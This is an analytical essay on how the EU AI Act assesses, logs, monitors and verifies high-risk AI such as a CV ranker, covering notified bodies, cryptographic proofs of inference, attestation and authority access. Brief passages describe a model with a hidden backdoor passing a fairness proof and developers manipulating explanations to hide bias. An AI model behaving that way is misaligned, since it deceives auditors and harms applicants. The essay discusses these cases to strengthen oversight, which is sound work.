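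In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) analysed the draft Act as a system of auditing. They supported it overall, but asked for stronger safeguards where providers check themselves and for legislators to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria. The two requests are linked, because a firm that checks its own product against a vague criterion will rarely find that it fails. Legislators left the three steps of Annex VI almost unchanged from the draft, and the standards have yet to supply the verifiable criteria.

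#### The breast implants that passed

An outside assessor can miss a fraud too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, which needed a notified body's approval under EU law. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, assessed PIP's quality system and made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. It did not examine the business records or have implants tested. In 2010 the French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheaper industrial silicone instead of the approved material.

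Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the manufacturer was using the wrong silicone. In case C-219/15, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court accepted that the body's work was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a careless body must pay them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts disagreed with one another on similar claims, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

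A provider of face recognition software could do something similar by submitting an honest file about a carefully tested model and then shipping a cheaper one under the same version number. An assessor would find nothing wrong in the file, but might notice the switch at once by rerunning the test on a copy taken from a customer. The Act gives notified bodies more scope than TÜV Rheinland used, since Annex VII lets them run additional tests during their periodic audits. However, the Act does not require these tests or mention unannounced visits. EU medical device law has required both since its reform in 2017, with an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

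#### Who chooses and pays the assessor

TÜV Rheinland was also working for a client. The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess and bars them from consultancy that would conflict with their judgement. But a provider chooses its own notified body and can take its next system to a different one, so a strict body risks losing business.

The best evidence on how much this matters is a two-year experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and these auditors typically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and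 had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. Emissions also have a correct reading and a legal limit. A second team could catch an assessor who recorded a false miss rate for a system that ranks CVs, but not one who recorded the true rate and was too lenient in judging it acceptable.

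One of the 2026 changes adopts part of this design. The AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment these systems need. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and loses the job if it performs badly. The provider still pays the body directly but no longer chooses it, so a body gains nothing from a reputation among providers for leniency.

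Few systems will come under this arrangement, because among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems ever need outside assessment. If the developer of a large language model sold its own CV ranker, the AI Office would supervise the product, but only the developer would assess it before sale.

#### How AI auditors work

An early audit of a hiring product shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of working with the provider. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) examined software from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with short computer games. The university researchers had access to the source code, which few outside auditors get, and confirmed that the software carried out the bias checks pymetrics had promised. But pymetrics paid for the audit, and its chief executive co-wrote the paper. The audit seems to have answered its own questions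 honestly, but it did not examine whether the games picked people who were good at the job, which a rejected applicant might have wanted to know.

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, catalogued 189 organisations whose work involved or was directly relevant to algorithmic audits, surveyed 152 people in the field and interviewed ten. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards, publication of the main findings, and formal evaluation of the auditors, possibly through accreditation. Without common standards, two auditors can measure different things in the same system and both report that it passed.

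Notified bodies will need official designation, unlike most AI auditors, but their methods are less settled. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025 for organisations that certify AI management systems, covers audits of a company's procedures rather than its AI systems. The European standard on how to assess AI systems under the Act, prEN 18285, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

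## Is the system in use still the one that was tested?

An assessment examines one version of a system at one time. Suppose the software firm assesses version 3.2 of its CV ranker in January 2028 and reports miss rates of 18% for women and 12% for men. The logistics company buys the product and uses it to rank its 400 applicants in October. The report may be accurate about the system tested in January but wrong about the October ranking. The firm may have updated the ranker since January, the applicants may differ from those in the test, or the people who checked the ranker may have seen a different system from the one employers use.

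### Updates and "substantial modification"

The Act requires a new assessment after an update only if the update is a *substantial modification* (Article 43(4)). Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 25, an employer that makes such a change takes on a provider's duties.

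| Change to the CV ranker | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The firm corrects a spelling mistake on the screen | No, because it does not affect compliance |
| The firm retrains the model every quarter, as its technical file announced | No, if the new version stays within what the firm planned and assessed |
| The firm switches to a cheaper language model, which it had not planned | Yes, if the switch affects compliance |
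| The firm starts selling the ranker for accountants | Yes, because the purpose changes |
| An employer reads the top 20 applications instead of the top 100 | Probably not, because the employer only changes a setting |

The switch to a cheaper model shows a weakness in the definition. The firm has to know whether the change affects compliance before it knows whether it must reassess compliance. If the new version misses 21% of suitable women instead of 18%, the firm can argue that it still complies, since the Act sets no threshold. A rise of three points on a fresh sample of 400 women could also easily be due to chance. If the firm decides the modification is substantial, it carries out the new assessment itself, as it did the first.

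Much therefore depends on which changes the firm plans in advance. A useful plan would set a definite condition, such as releasing a retrained model only if it misses fewer than 20% of suitable women and fewer than 20% of suitable men on applications it has never seen. In the United States, makers of medical devices can submit a similar "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA, describing the future changes, how they will test each one and what risks the changes carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. Nobody outside the software firm has to approve its plan for the CV ranker.

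The definition of substantial modification also affects rankers sold before December 2027. These are exempt until their design changes significantly, and recital 177 of the Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A firm may therefore lose its exemption if it redesigns a biased ranker to halve the gap between women and men, though it can keep the exemption by leaving the ranker alone.

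### When the applicants change

A ranker can get worse even if nobody changes it. In the firm's training data, a CV that closely matched the job description usually came from someone who had done similar work. If applicants now ask chatbots to rewrite their CVs for each advertisement, a close match is weaker evidence of experience.

The firm can easily detect some changes of this kind by comparing the length, vocabulary and scores of new CVs with those in its test data. But this comparison does not show whether the ranker makes more mistakes. To find that out, recruiters have to judge new applications, including some that the ranker placed near the bottom, because an employer that follows up only the people it hires will never find the good applicants it missed.

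*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötleş, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that predicts which patients will catch an infection in hospital. It compared the model's results on past records from 2019–20 with its results in live use on 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021. In live use, the model ranked patients by risk almost as well as before. The probability that it gave a patient who later became infected a higher score than one who did not fell from 0.778 to 0.767, well within the margin of error. But its predicted probabilities were less accurate. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), rose from 0.163 to 0.189.

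An employer that always reads the top 20 applications might not notice the decline, because it relies only on their order, but one that reads every application scoring above 60 could suddenly receive far too many or too few.

Ötleş and colleagues attributed most of the decline to the way the hospital's live computer system extracted and prepared the data, rather than to changes in patients or treatment. A test on stored records had not covered that part of the system. The equivalent for the CV ranker would be testing it on clean text and then using it on scanned documents.

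The conditions in which a system is used can also change quickly. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied a commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 24 US hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The number of patients fell by 35%, yet the model produced 43% more alerts a day, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The study counted alerts but did not measure how many were wrong, and some of the increase may have been justified because the remaining patients were sicker. One of the hospitals, at the University of Michigan, switched the model off.

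### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 requires the software firm to collect and analyse data on the ranker's performance throughout its life, and to check that it still complies. The firm must describe how it will do this in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Employers hold much of the evidence. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system as its instructions describe and to inform the firm where relevant, but it does not expressly require them to have recruiters reread rejected applications.

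The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for the plan. In July 2026 the European Union replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools apply. According to Recital 41 of the amending regulation, providers should be free to design monitoring that suits their organisation. But one firm may track miss rates for women and men while another tracks only complaints and server failures, and an authority then cannot compare their products.

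### What a log must contain

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Providers of other systems, such as a CV ranker, have to work out what to record.

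To reconstruct why the applicant ranked 230th was rejected, someone would need at least the following:

| Record | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Time, vacancy and application | 9 October 2028, 10:42; vacancy 52; application 187 | Finding the right entry |
| Exact version of everything that affects the score | Ranker 3.2, its language model, prompt and settings | Finding the test report that applies |
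| The input as the ranker received it | Text extracted from the CV, and the job description | Noticing that the second page of the CV was lost |
| The score and rank | 41 points, 230th of 400 | Comparing the result with a new run |
| The scores of the other 399 applicants | 88, 86, 85 and so on | Confirming the rank |
| The cut-off and the list on the screen | Top 20 | Knowing whether the recruiter could have seen the application |
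| What the recruiter did | Moved two others up; rejected the rest on 12 October | Separating the employer's part from the ranker's |

An entry about her alone would not be enough, because her rank depends on everyone else's scores. With 41 points, she might have ranked 150th for another vacancy.

Whoever controls the logs, the provider (Article 19) or the deployer (Article 26), must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The technical documentation must be kept for ten years. If the applicant brings a claim in May 2029, she may find that the test report for version 3.2 still exists but that nobody can show which version scored her CV. Data protection law also limits how long companies can keep logs, because it requires them to delete personal data they no longer need. A sensible employer would keep the logs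 until the deadline for discrimination claims has passed, and longer if someone complains.

The logs also have to be trustworthy. In their checklist, Buscemi and colleagues ask for tamper-evident logs and version records for reproducing an earlier state of the system. Neither shows that the log entries were accurate when the system wrote them.

### When the assessor sees a different system

Many employers will use a CV ranker over the internet without having a copy of it. An assessor who tests it the same way sends in CVs and receives scores, but cannot tell which model produced them. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road, so correct laboratory measurements did not show what the cars emitted in traffic.

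The software firm may itself be deceived. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a company hosting a language model can save money by running a smaller or more compressed model than it advertises. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service between the user and the developer could substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could tamper with the answers. Anthropic considers the quality of an answer an unreliable way to tell which model produced it.

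Rerunning the test on the ranker that ordinary customers receive would reveal a permanent difference from the one that was assessed, but it might miss a switch made only for some customers or on some days.

The best-known proposal for a stronger safeguard is *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and lawyers. It argues that publishing source code is neither necessary for holding a decision-maker to account nor sufficient, since people can't tell from the code whether an organisation used it in their case. It proposes that organisations show "procedural regularity", meaning that they fixed a rule in advance and applied it to everyone. An organisation would commit itself to a rule without revealing it, and later prove that each decision followed from that rule. One of the paper's examples is the US visa lottery, where losing entrants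 can't check that the draw was fair.

### Committing to a model

A *cryptographic commitment* binds a firm to a file's exact contents without publishing them. The software firm adds a long random number to the ranker's files and runs them through a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short fingerprint. The same files always give the same fingerprint, and changing a single weight changes it completely. Nobody can feasibly find different files with the same fingerprint. Without the random number, a competitor could work out a small model, such as a three-term formula, by hashing guesses at its weights until a fingerprint matched.

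In the CV-ranking case, the procedure could work like this:

1. In January, the firm commits to the weights, code, prompt and settings of version 3.2. The person who tests that copy writes its fingerprint in the test report.
2. In October, the log records the fingerprint of the ranker in use next to each score.
3. If an applicant complains, the authority obtains the files and the random number, calculates the fingerprint again and compares all three.

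Fingerprints can protect the log too. If each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous entry, anyone who changes an old entry must also recompute every later fingerprint to avoid a mismatch. The firm could do this itself, so it would have to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider from time to time.

Even so, the firm writes the log and could enter January's fingerprint next to a score from another model. An authority that has the files can rerun the application to check. With a language model, however, the result may differ slightly even if everyone is honest. Rounding errors depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can vary with the software and with how many requests it handles together. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that one changed word can alter everything the model writes after it.

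### Proving that the committed model gave the score

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the firm show, without revealing its model, that a score came from the model it committed to. Under the three-term formula, an applicant with eight years' experience, a diploma and a career gap gets 2 × 8 + 10 − 5 = 21 points. The firm has already committed to the weights 2, 10 and −5. It writes the calculation as a set of equations and proves that it knows weights that satisfy them and match the commitment. The applicant can check the proof against the commitment, her own details and the score of 21, and she learns nothing about the weights beyond what her score reveals. However, three applicants with suitably different profiles could compare their scores and solve for all three weights.

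For a neural network, most of the work consists of multiplying numbers and adding up the products. Checking a sum of a million products directly would mean repeating the calculation. The *sumcheck protocol*, which Xia and colleagues describe as one of the main building blocks of these proofs, reduces it to 20 short rounds, since 2²⁰ is about a million. In each round the prover sends a simple polynomial, the checker replies with a random number, and the number of remaining terms halves. A prover who lied about the total must send a wrong polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if the random numbers come from *N* possibilities, the probability that a lie survives all *n* rounds is at most:

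n × d / N

With 20 rounds, degree 2 and numbers of the size Sable uses (N ≈ 2¹²⁴), this probability is below one in 10³⁵. For functions that are awkward to express as sums, the prover uses a table fixed in advance and shows that every value it used appears there.

Producing the proof takes far longer than running the model, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value, but the time needed has fallen quickly. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) still cited an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters (a token is a word or part of one). This estimate multiplied the time for one pass through the model by 2,000. Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once, so part of the improvement since then comes from no longer repeating work.

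| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | Image classifier, 15 million parameters | One image | 88.3 seconds |
| zkPyTorch | The same classifier | One image | 2.2 seconds |
| zkLLM | Language model, 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| Sable | Language model, 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | Language model, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | By default, the next token after a text of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 |

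The figures for the image classifier come from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). Those for FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, come from Solberg, whose own system competes with it. The systems ran on different hardware and with different security settings, so the table gives only orders of magnitude and can't be used to rank them. The image classifier is probably closest in size to a ranker that turns each CV into a list of numbers, and a proof for such a ranker already takes little compute.

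Proofs are now feasible for a ranker built on a large language model too. Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens with Sable at 6.4 cents. If each CV fits into that length together with the job description, proving all 400 scores would cost about $26. It would take one graphics processor around ten hours, or seven if it handled four applications at a time. That would be far too slow for a chatbot, but an employer that takes weeks to fill a vacancy could wait overnight. The employer could also ask for proofs only after a complaint, if it had kept the inputs. One proof would be enough to verify the applicant's score, but verifying that she ranked 230th would require proofs of all 400 scores.

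Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights. At 400 applications per vacancy, the firm would reach that number after 48 vacancies, so it could show the proofs only to an auditor whom it trusted with the model. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are much smaller, at about 18.8 MB compared with 135 MiB for Sable.

The other drawback is that both systems avoid the rounding problem by proving a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picked the same next word as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The whole-number versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A software firm that tested the original ranker and then sold the whole-number version would again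 be selling a system that nobody had tested. The firm therefore has to run the January test on the whole-number version, which is the one it will later prove.

Methods that need less computation also check less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a path through the network. zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with seven billion parameters. The faster method's proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and it reveals the model's weights along that path.

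### Trusted hardware

*Attestation* replaces the mathematical proof with a signed statement from a computer chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how it could work for a funding body that uses AI to help judge applications, a case much like CV ranking. The processor sets aside an area of memory that even the machine's operator can't read. It takes a fingerprint of the software and data loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outsider then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.

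Cryptographic proofs are slow. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what the model needs to read the same text. Trusted hardware is fast, as Xia and colleagues note, but relying on it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, its security keys and its resistance to attack. Someone also has to keep the list of approved fingerprints up to date, or the check will reject a legitimate new version or accept one that should have been withdrawn.

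*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the tests themselves in such an environment. The provider loads the model, the auditor loads the test and its data, and neither has to show its material to the other. The hardware signs the results, which go into a public register with the model's identity. An employer could then check that the ranker answering its requests is the one with the published results. For an ordinary CV ranker, this seems a better choice than a cryptographic proof for every score, because the main risk is an unreported update rather than an attack on the chip. However, the fingerprint covers only what runs inside the protected area, so if the employer extracts the text from CVs on its own computers, a fault there will go unnoticed.

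### Proofs of fairness, and the data behind them

The firm could also prove a statement about the whole ranker, such as its 18% and 12% miss rates. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is an early system for certifying the fairness of small networks without disclosing them. *FairZK* (2025) extends such proofs to a model with 47 million parameters and takes 343 seconds.

These proofs establish that the firm did a calculation correctly, but not that it used suitable data. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the provider commits to a model and a data set, adjusts the model's output until it meets a fairness measure on that data set, and then proves that it does. If the data set contains no translated CVs, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover them. If the recruiters who judged the applications were prejudiced against career gaps, the proof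 will confirm that the ranker's output matches their judgments. A model with a hidden backdoor could also pass, as long as no input in the data set triggers it.

Letting someone else choose the data removes part of this problem. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the provider first commits to a trained model, and an auditor then picks the inputs on which the provider must prove its claimed result. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the operations that the proof covers took between 16 and 131 seconds on a 512-token text. The auditor still needs correct answers to compare the results with, which for a CV ranker come from recruiters. FairZK avoids test data by calculating fairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, but such a measure does not count the suitable women the ranker missed.

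The choice of measure can decide the result even when everyone agrees on the data. Suppose the firm's 2,000 test applications came from 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the ranker placed these numbers above the cut-off:

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 328 of 400 | 72 of 600 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Men | 352 of 400 | 48 of 600 | 400 of 1,000 |

The firm could prove that the ranker selects 40% of women and 40% of men, while an auditor could prove that it misses 18% of suitable women and only 12% of suitable men. Cryptography can't determine which measure belongs in the test report. Under Annex IV, the firm chooses and must justify its choice.

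## How does information reach the authorities, and can they use it?

A market surveillance authority may want to apply its own measure to the CV ranker, such as the share of suitable women the ranker misses. It needs the firm's test data or a working copy of the ranker to do this, and the Act lets it demand both. But nobody sends the authority a hiring tool's file before the tool is sold, so the authority first needs a reason to ask.

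### From a complaint to the source code

Suppose the applicant ranked 230th complains in February 2029, four months after her rejection. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, a guide for the public, explains that anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain. Article 85 requires the authority to take complaints into account but does not promise her an investigation. If the authority takes up the case, it could proceed like this:

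1. It sends the software firm a reasoned request under Article 21. The firm must supply all the information and documentation needed to show that the ranker complies, in an official EU language that the authority easily understands. It must also open any automatic logs under its control. If the logistics company holds the logs, the authority has to ask the company.
2. Under Article 74(12), it gets full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires. It could recount the miss rates from the 2,000 test applications or look through a sample of the 60,000 used for training.
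3. It tests the ranker itself. The EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, lets authorities inspect premises without warning and buy products under a cover identity. An inspector could subscribe as an invented employer and test the version that ordinary customers receive.
4. Under Article 74(13), it makes another reasoned request, this time for the source code. It must need the code to assess compliance, and it must have exhausted the tests and checks based on the firm's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

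A firm that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. If the ranker breaks the rules, the authority can order the firm to fix it, and can restrict or withdraw the ranker if the firm does not.

Source code may reveal little about how a neural network behaves. It may be a short program that loads the weights and multiplies them by the inputs, and it could be identical for a fair ranker and a biased one. The two would then differ in their weights, which Article 74(13) does not mention. An authority could argue that the firm must provide the weights under Regulation 2019/1020, which covers data on the technical aspects of a product. The firm might reply that the weights are its most valuable asset and deserve at least the protection that the Act gives to source code. Annex VII, by contrast, gives notified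 bodies conditional access to the model's parameters but not to the source code.

Article 78 requires authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Where police, immigration or asylum authorities are the providers of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it.

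### What providers must report without being asked

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where the incident happened. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

| What happened | Latest date for the report |
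|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must investigate the incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them.

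Unlawful discrimination by the CV ranker could be a serious incident, which the firm would have to report within 15 days. If it harmed applicants in several countries, it might count as a widespread infringement, and the firm would have two days to report it. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2025 and published a draft for consultation that September. The draft covers indirect causes, such as a faulty scan analysis that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. By the same reasoning, the ranker could cause an incident even though a recruiter makes the decision.

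But these deadlines suit accidents better than discrimination by ranking systems. A hospital knows when a patient has died, whereas discrimination may only become visible in the statistics of thousands of applications. A firm that never compares the results for women and men may never become "aware" of it, so the firms that monitor their products most carefully will have the most to report.

### How equality bodies get the file

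The applicant could also turn to her country's equality body. Under Article 77, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including data protection authorities and ombudsmen, can obtain information about AI systems if they need it for their work. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, counts 208 such bodies, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

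Until July 2026, Article 77 let an equality body request the documentation directly, as long as it informed the market surveillance authority. Under the European Union's revised rules, the equality body asks the authority, which must obtain the material from the software firm or the employer if it does not already have it. The authority must do so "without undue delay", but the Act does not specify a number of days.

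The amendment also widened what these bodies can request. The old article covered documentation on the systems listed in Annex III, while the new one also covers information and no longer mentions Annex III. The material must be in accessible language and a machine-readable format, so an equality body could load the test results into its own software. If the documents don't show whether the ranker discriminates, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

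Recital 36 of the amending regulation confirms that these bodies keep any powers they have under other laws. A data protection authority can therefore still use the GDPR to demand information directly from the logistics company. The change could harm an equality body with weaker powers under national law more, because its request may wait behind the other work of an office that has not studied the case. The single route also has advantages, since the software firm need not answer several public bodies that want the same file, and the market surveillance authority learns that somebody suspects discrimination.

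### When the AI Office is in charge

The AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It also supervises companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models or on those of another company in their group. The Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If the logistics company bought its ranker from one of these companies, it would therefore remain under its national authority, and a rejected application could involve both that authority and the AI Office.

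National authorities keep several kinds of system even where the model and the system come from one company:

- AI related to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices
- AI used in critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2)
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- AI for the administration of justice

The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, and the new Articles 75a to 75d set out how it may use them. It can send a simple request, which a company may ignore, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. It can also issue a formal decision, which the company must answer in full. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot demand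 the AI Office's case file.

The AI Office can also order a company to provide access to a system, explain it, and keep all the data and documents the Office needs. Without such an order, a company may delete its logs after six months, so acting early could preserve the records needed to reconstruct the applicant's ranking. A company that resists faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or up to about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion.

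A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these providers can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. Incident reports also go to the AI Office, which forwards the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the developer's representative is in Ireland and the rejected applicant lives in Poland, this rule does not ensure that the Polish authority is told about the incident.

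### Is it enough for a trusted body to see everything?

Söderlund (2025) argues in *High-risk AI transparency* that the Act introduces qualified transparency, an idea developed by the US legal scholar Frank Pasquale. A firm that publishes a trade secret loses it for good, and applicants who knew exactly what a ranking system rewards could tailor their CVs to it. Disclosing the information only to an inspector who keeps it confidential avoids both problems. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows laws that require disclosure to public authorities in the public interest, so the software firm could not refuse a lawful request merely by calling its test results secret.

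According to Söderlund, besides having access, the trusted body needs to understand the technology and its social effects, be independent, and be able to punish. The Act provides for all of this on paper, but Söderlund expects three difficulties. First, providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, so qualified transparency will rarely prevent harm before a sale. Second, authorities have a very broad remit, covering banned practices and chatbots as well as high-risk systems. Third, being allowed to inspect a neural network does not mean that authorities can understand it.

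Söderlund also suggests that the Act could reduce what counts as a trade secret, since information that providers disclose under public standards might no longer qualify. I find this unconvincing because, even if a public standard requires a ranker's file to contain miss rates for women and men, it does not reveal any one firm's figures, and Article 78 obliges the authority to keep them confidential.

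*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) is more critical. It distinguishes disclosure, in which people see the original material, from communication, in which the material's owner describes it to them. Technical documentation is mostly communication, because the software firm decides what to test and how to word the result. An authority that reads the file therefore gets the firm's account of the ranker.

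Explanations of individual scores are especially easy for a firm to shape. Suppose the firm applies three post-hoc methods to the applicant's score. Two identify her career gap as the main reason for her low rank, and the third identifies her limited experience. The firm can give the authority only the third explanation without inventing anything. Busuioc and colleagues cite research showing that developers can also manipulate explanation methods to hide bias from outside auditors.

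They also object that confidentiality limits what an authority can pass on to journalists, campaigners or parliaments, who might question its conclusions or notice a pattern across several cases. They warn, too, that authorities would depend on providers to tell them where to look. They were writing about the 2021 draft. The final Act adds the right to complain and requires employers to report serious incidents to the authorities as well as the provider. This makes authorities less dependent on providers, though a complaint still requires someone to suspect that something went wrong.

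These criticisms point to a weakness in Söderlund's case. Even an authority with the right to see everything will normally start with the firm's file, and Article 74(13) requires it to try the firm's data and documentation before asking for the source code. A firm that falsifies its figures consistently therefore gives the authority less reason to use the powers that would reveal the falsification.

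But Busuioc and colleagues underestimate what an authority can find out without relying on the firm's account. They accept that access to source code and training data is real disclosure, and mainly doubt that overstretched authorities will use it. Testing a system while posing as a customer requires no source code and even less cooperation, because the firm does not know which customer is the inspector. An authority could test a few randomly chosen rankers this way each year, without waiting for a complaint or a suspicious-looking file. I think this would deter false figures more than reading the files more closely would.

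The case for publishing the original material is also stronger for government than for a private employer. Busuioc and colleagues begin with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities' algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Officials told those who challenged it that they could not access the inputs. A public body owes citizens reasons for its decisions. Busuioc and colleagues propose that it buy only systems whose providers give up secrecy, and they recommend interpretable models wherever these perform well enough. The logistics company owes its applicants less, and they could do little with the weights of its ranking model.

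The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Busuioc and colleagues want the original material to reach at least an independent supervisor with strong powers, and in some cases the public. The remaining dispute is over how much the public should learn once a supervisor has examined the material.

In a case Söderlund takes from Pasquale, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated in 2012 whether Google had manipulated its search results to favour its own services. The FTC closed the inquiry with a short public statement, and Pasquale suspected that political appointees had overruled the staff. In 2015 the FTC accidentally released part of a staff memo, which showed that the staff had recommended suing Google over other practices, but not this one. The European Commission investigated similar allegations and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. Differences in law,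 as well as in determination to act, could explain the different outcomes, but without the accidental release, outsiders would have had little basis for judging the FTC's decision.

The 2026 amendments partly address this problem. Under Article 75d, the AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments, including the parties' names, the main content and any penalty. The duty also appears to cover decisions that close a case without finding a breach, since these fall under the same article. It doesn't cover decisions not to investigate, and it binds only the AI Office. For an ordinary CV ranker, national law will determine how much the public learns. An authority could publish the ranker's miss rates and its own conclusion without revealing anything that would help a competitor copy the model.

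### How many authorities exist, and who works there?

Every member state had to designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which oversees notified bodies, by 2 August 2025, but most were late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (Pinto, 2025) found that ten days before the deadline, 13 of the 27 states had not announced their authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, counted only eight states on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. Three of the eight entries were still provisional in an April copy of the list.

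By 17 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine states had designated both kinds of authority. Twelve had made some progress, such as having a law pending or designating one of the two authorities, and six had designated neither. On 6 August, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that Denmark had yet to designate its national supervisor. Denmark was one of the states whose plans Pinto had been able to study a year earlier, so an announced plan does not reliably show that anyone can answer a complaint.

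All 27 states, by contrast, had named their fundamental rights bodies by June. Under the new Article 77, existing equality bodies therefore go to market surveillance authorities, which some countries had not yet set up when the EU adopted the article. Those countries have until December 2027, when the rules for hiring tools start to apply, to set them up.

CMS states that all member states complied and counts about 2,000 market surveillance authorities. Its figure seems to contradict these counts because it includes offices that already supervise toys, lifts, chemicals and other products, such as the Hellenic Recycling Agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. These offices may have to deal with AI inside the products they know, but they add nothing to the supervision of a CV ranker, which isn't part of any product.

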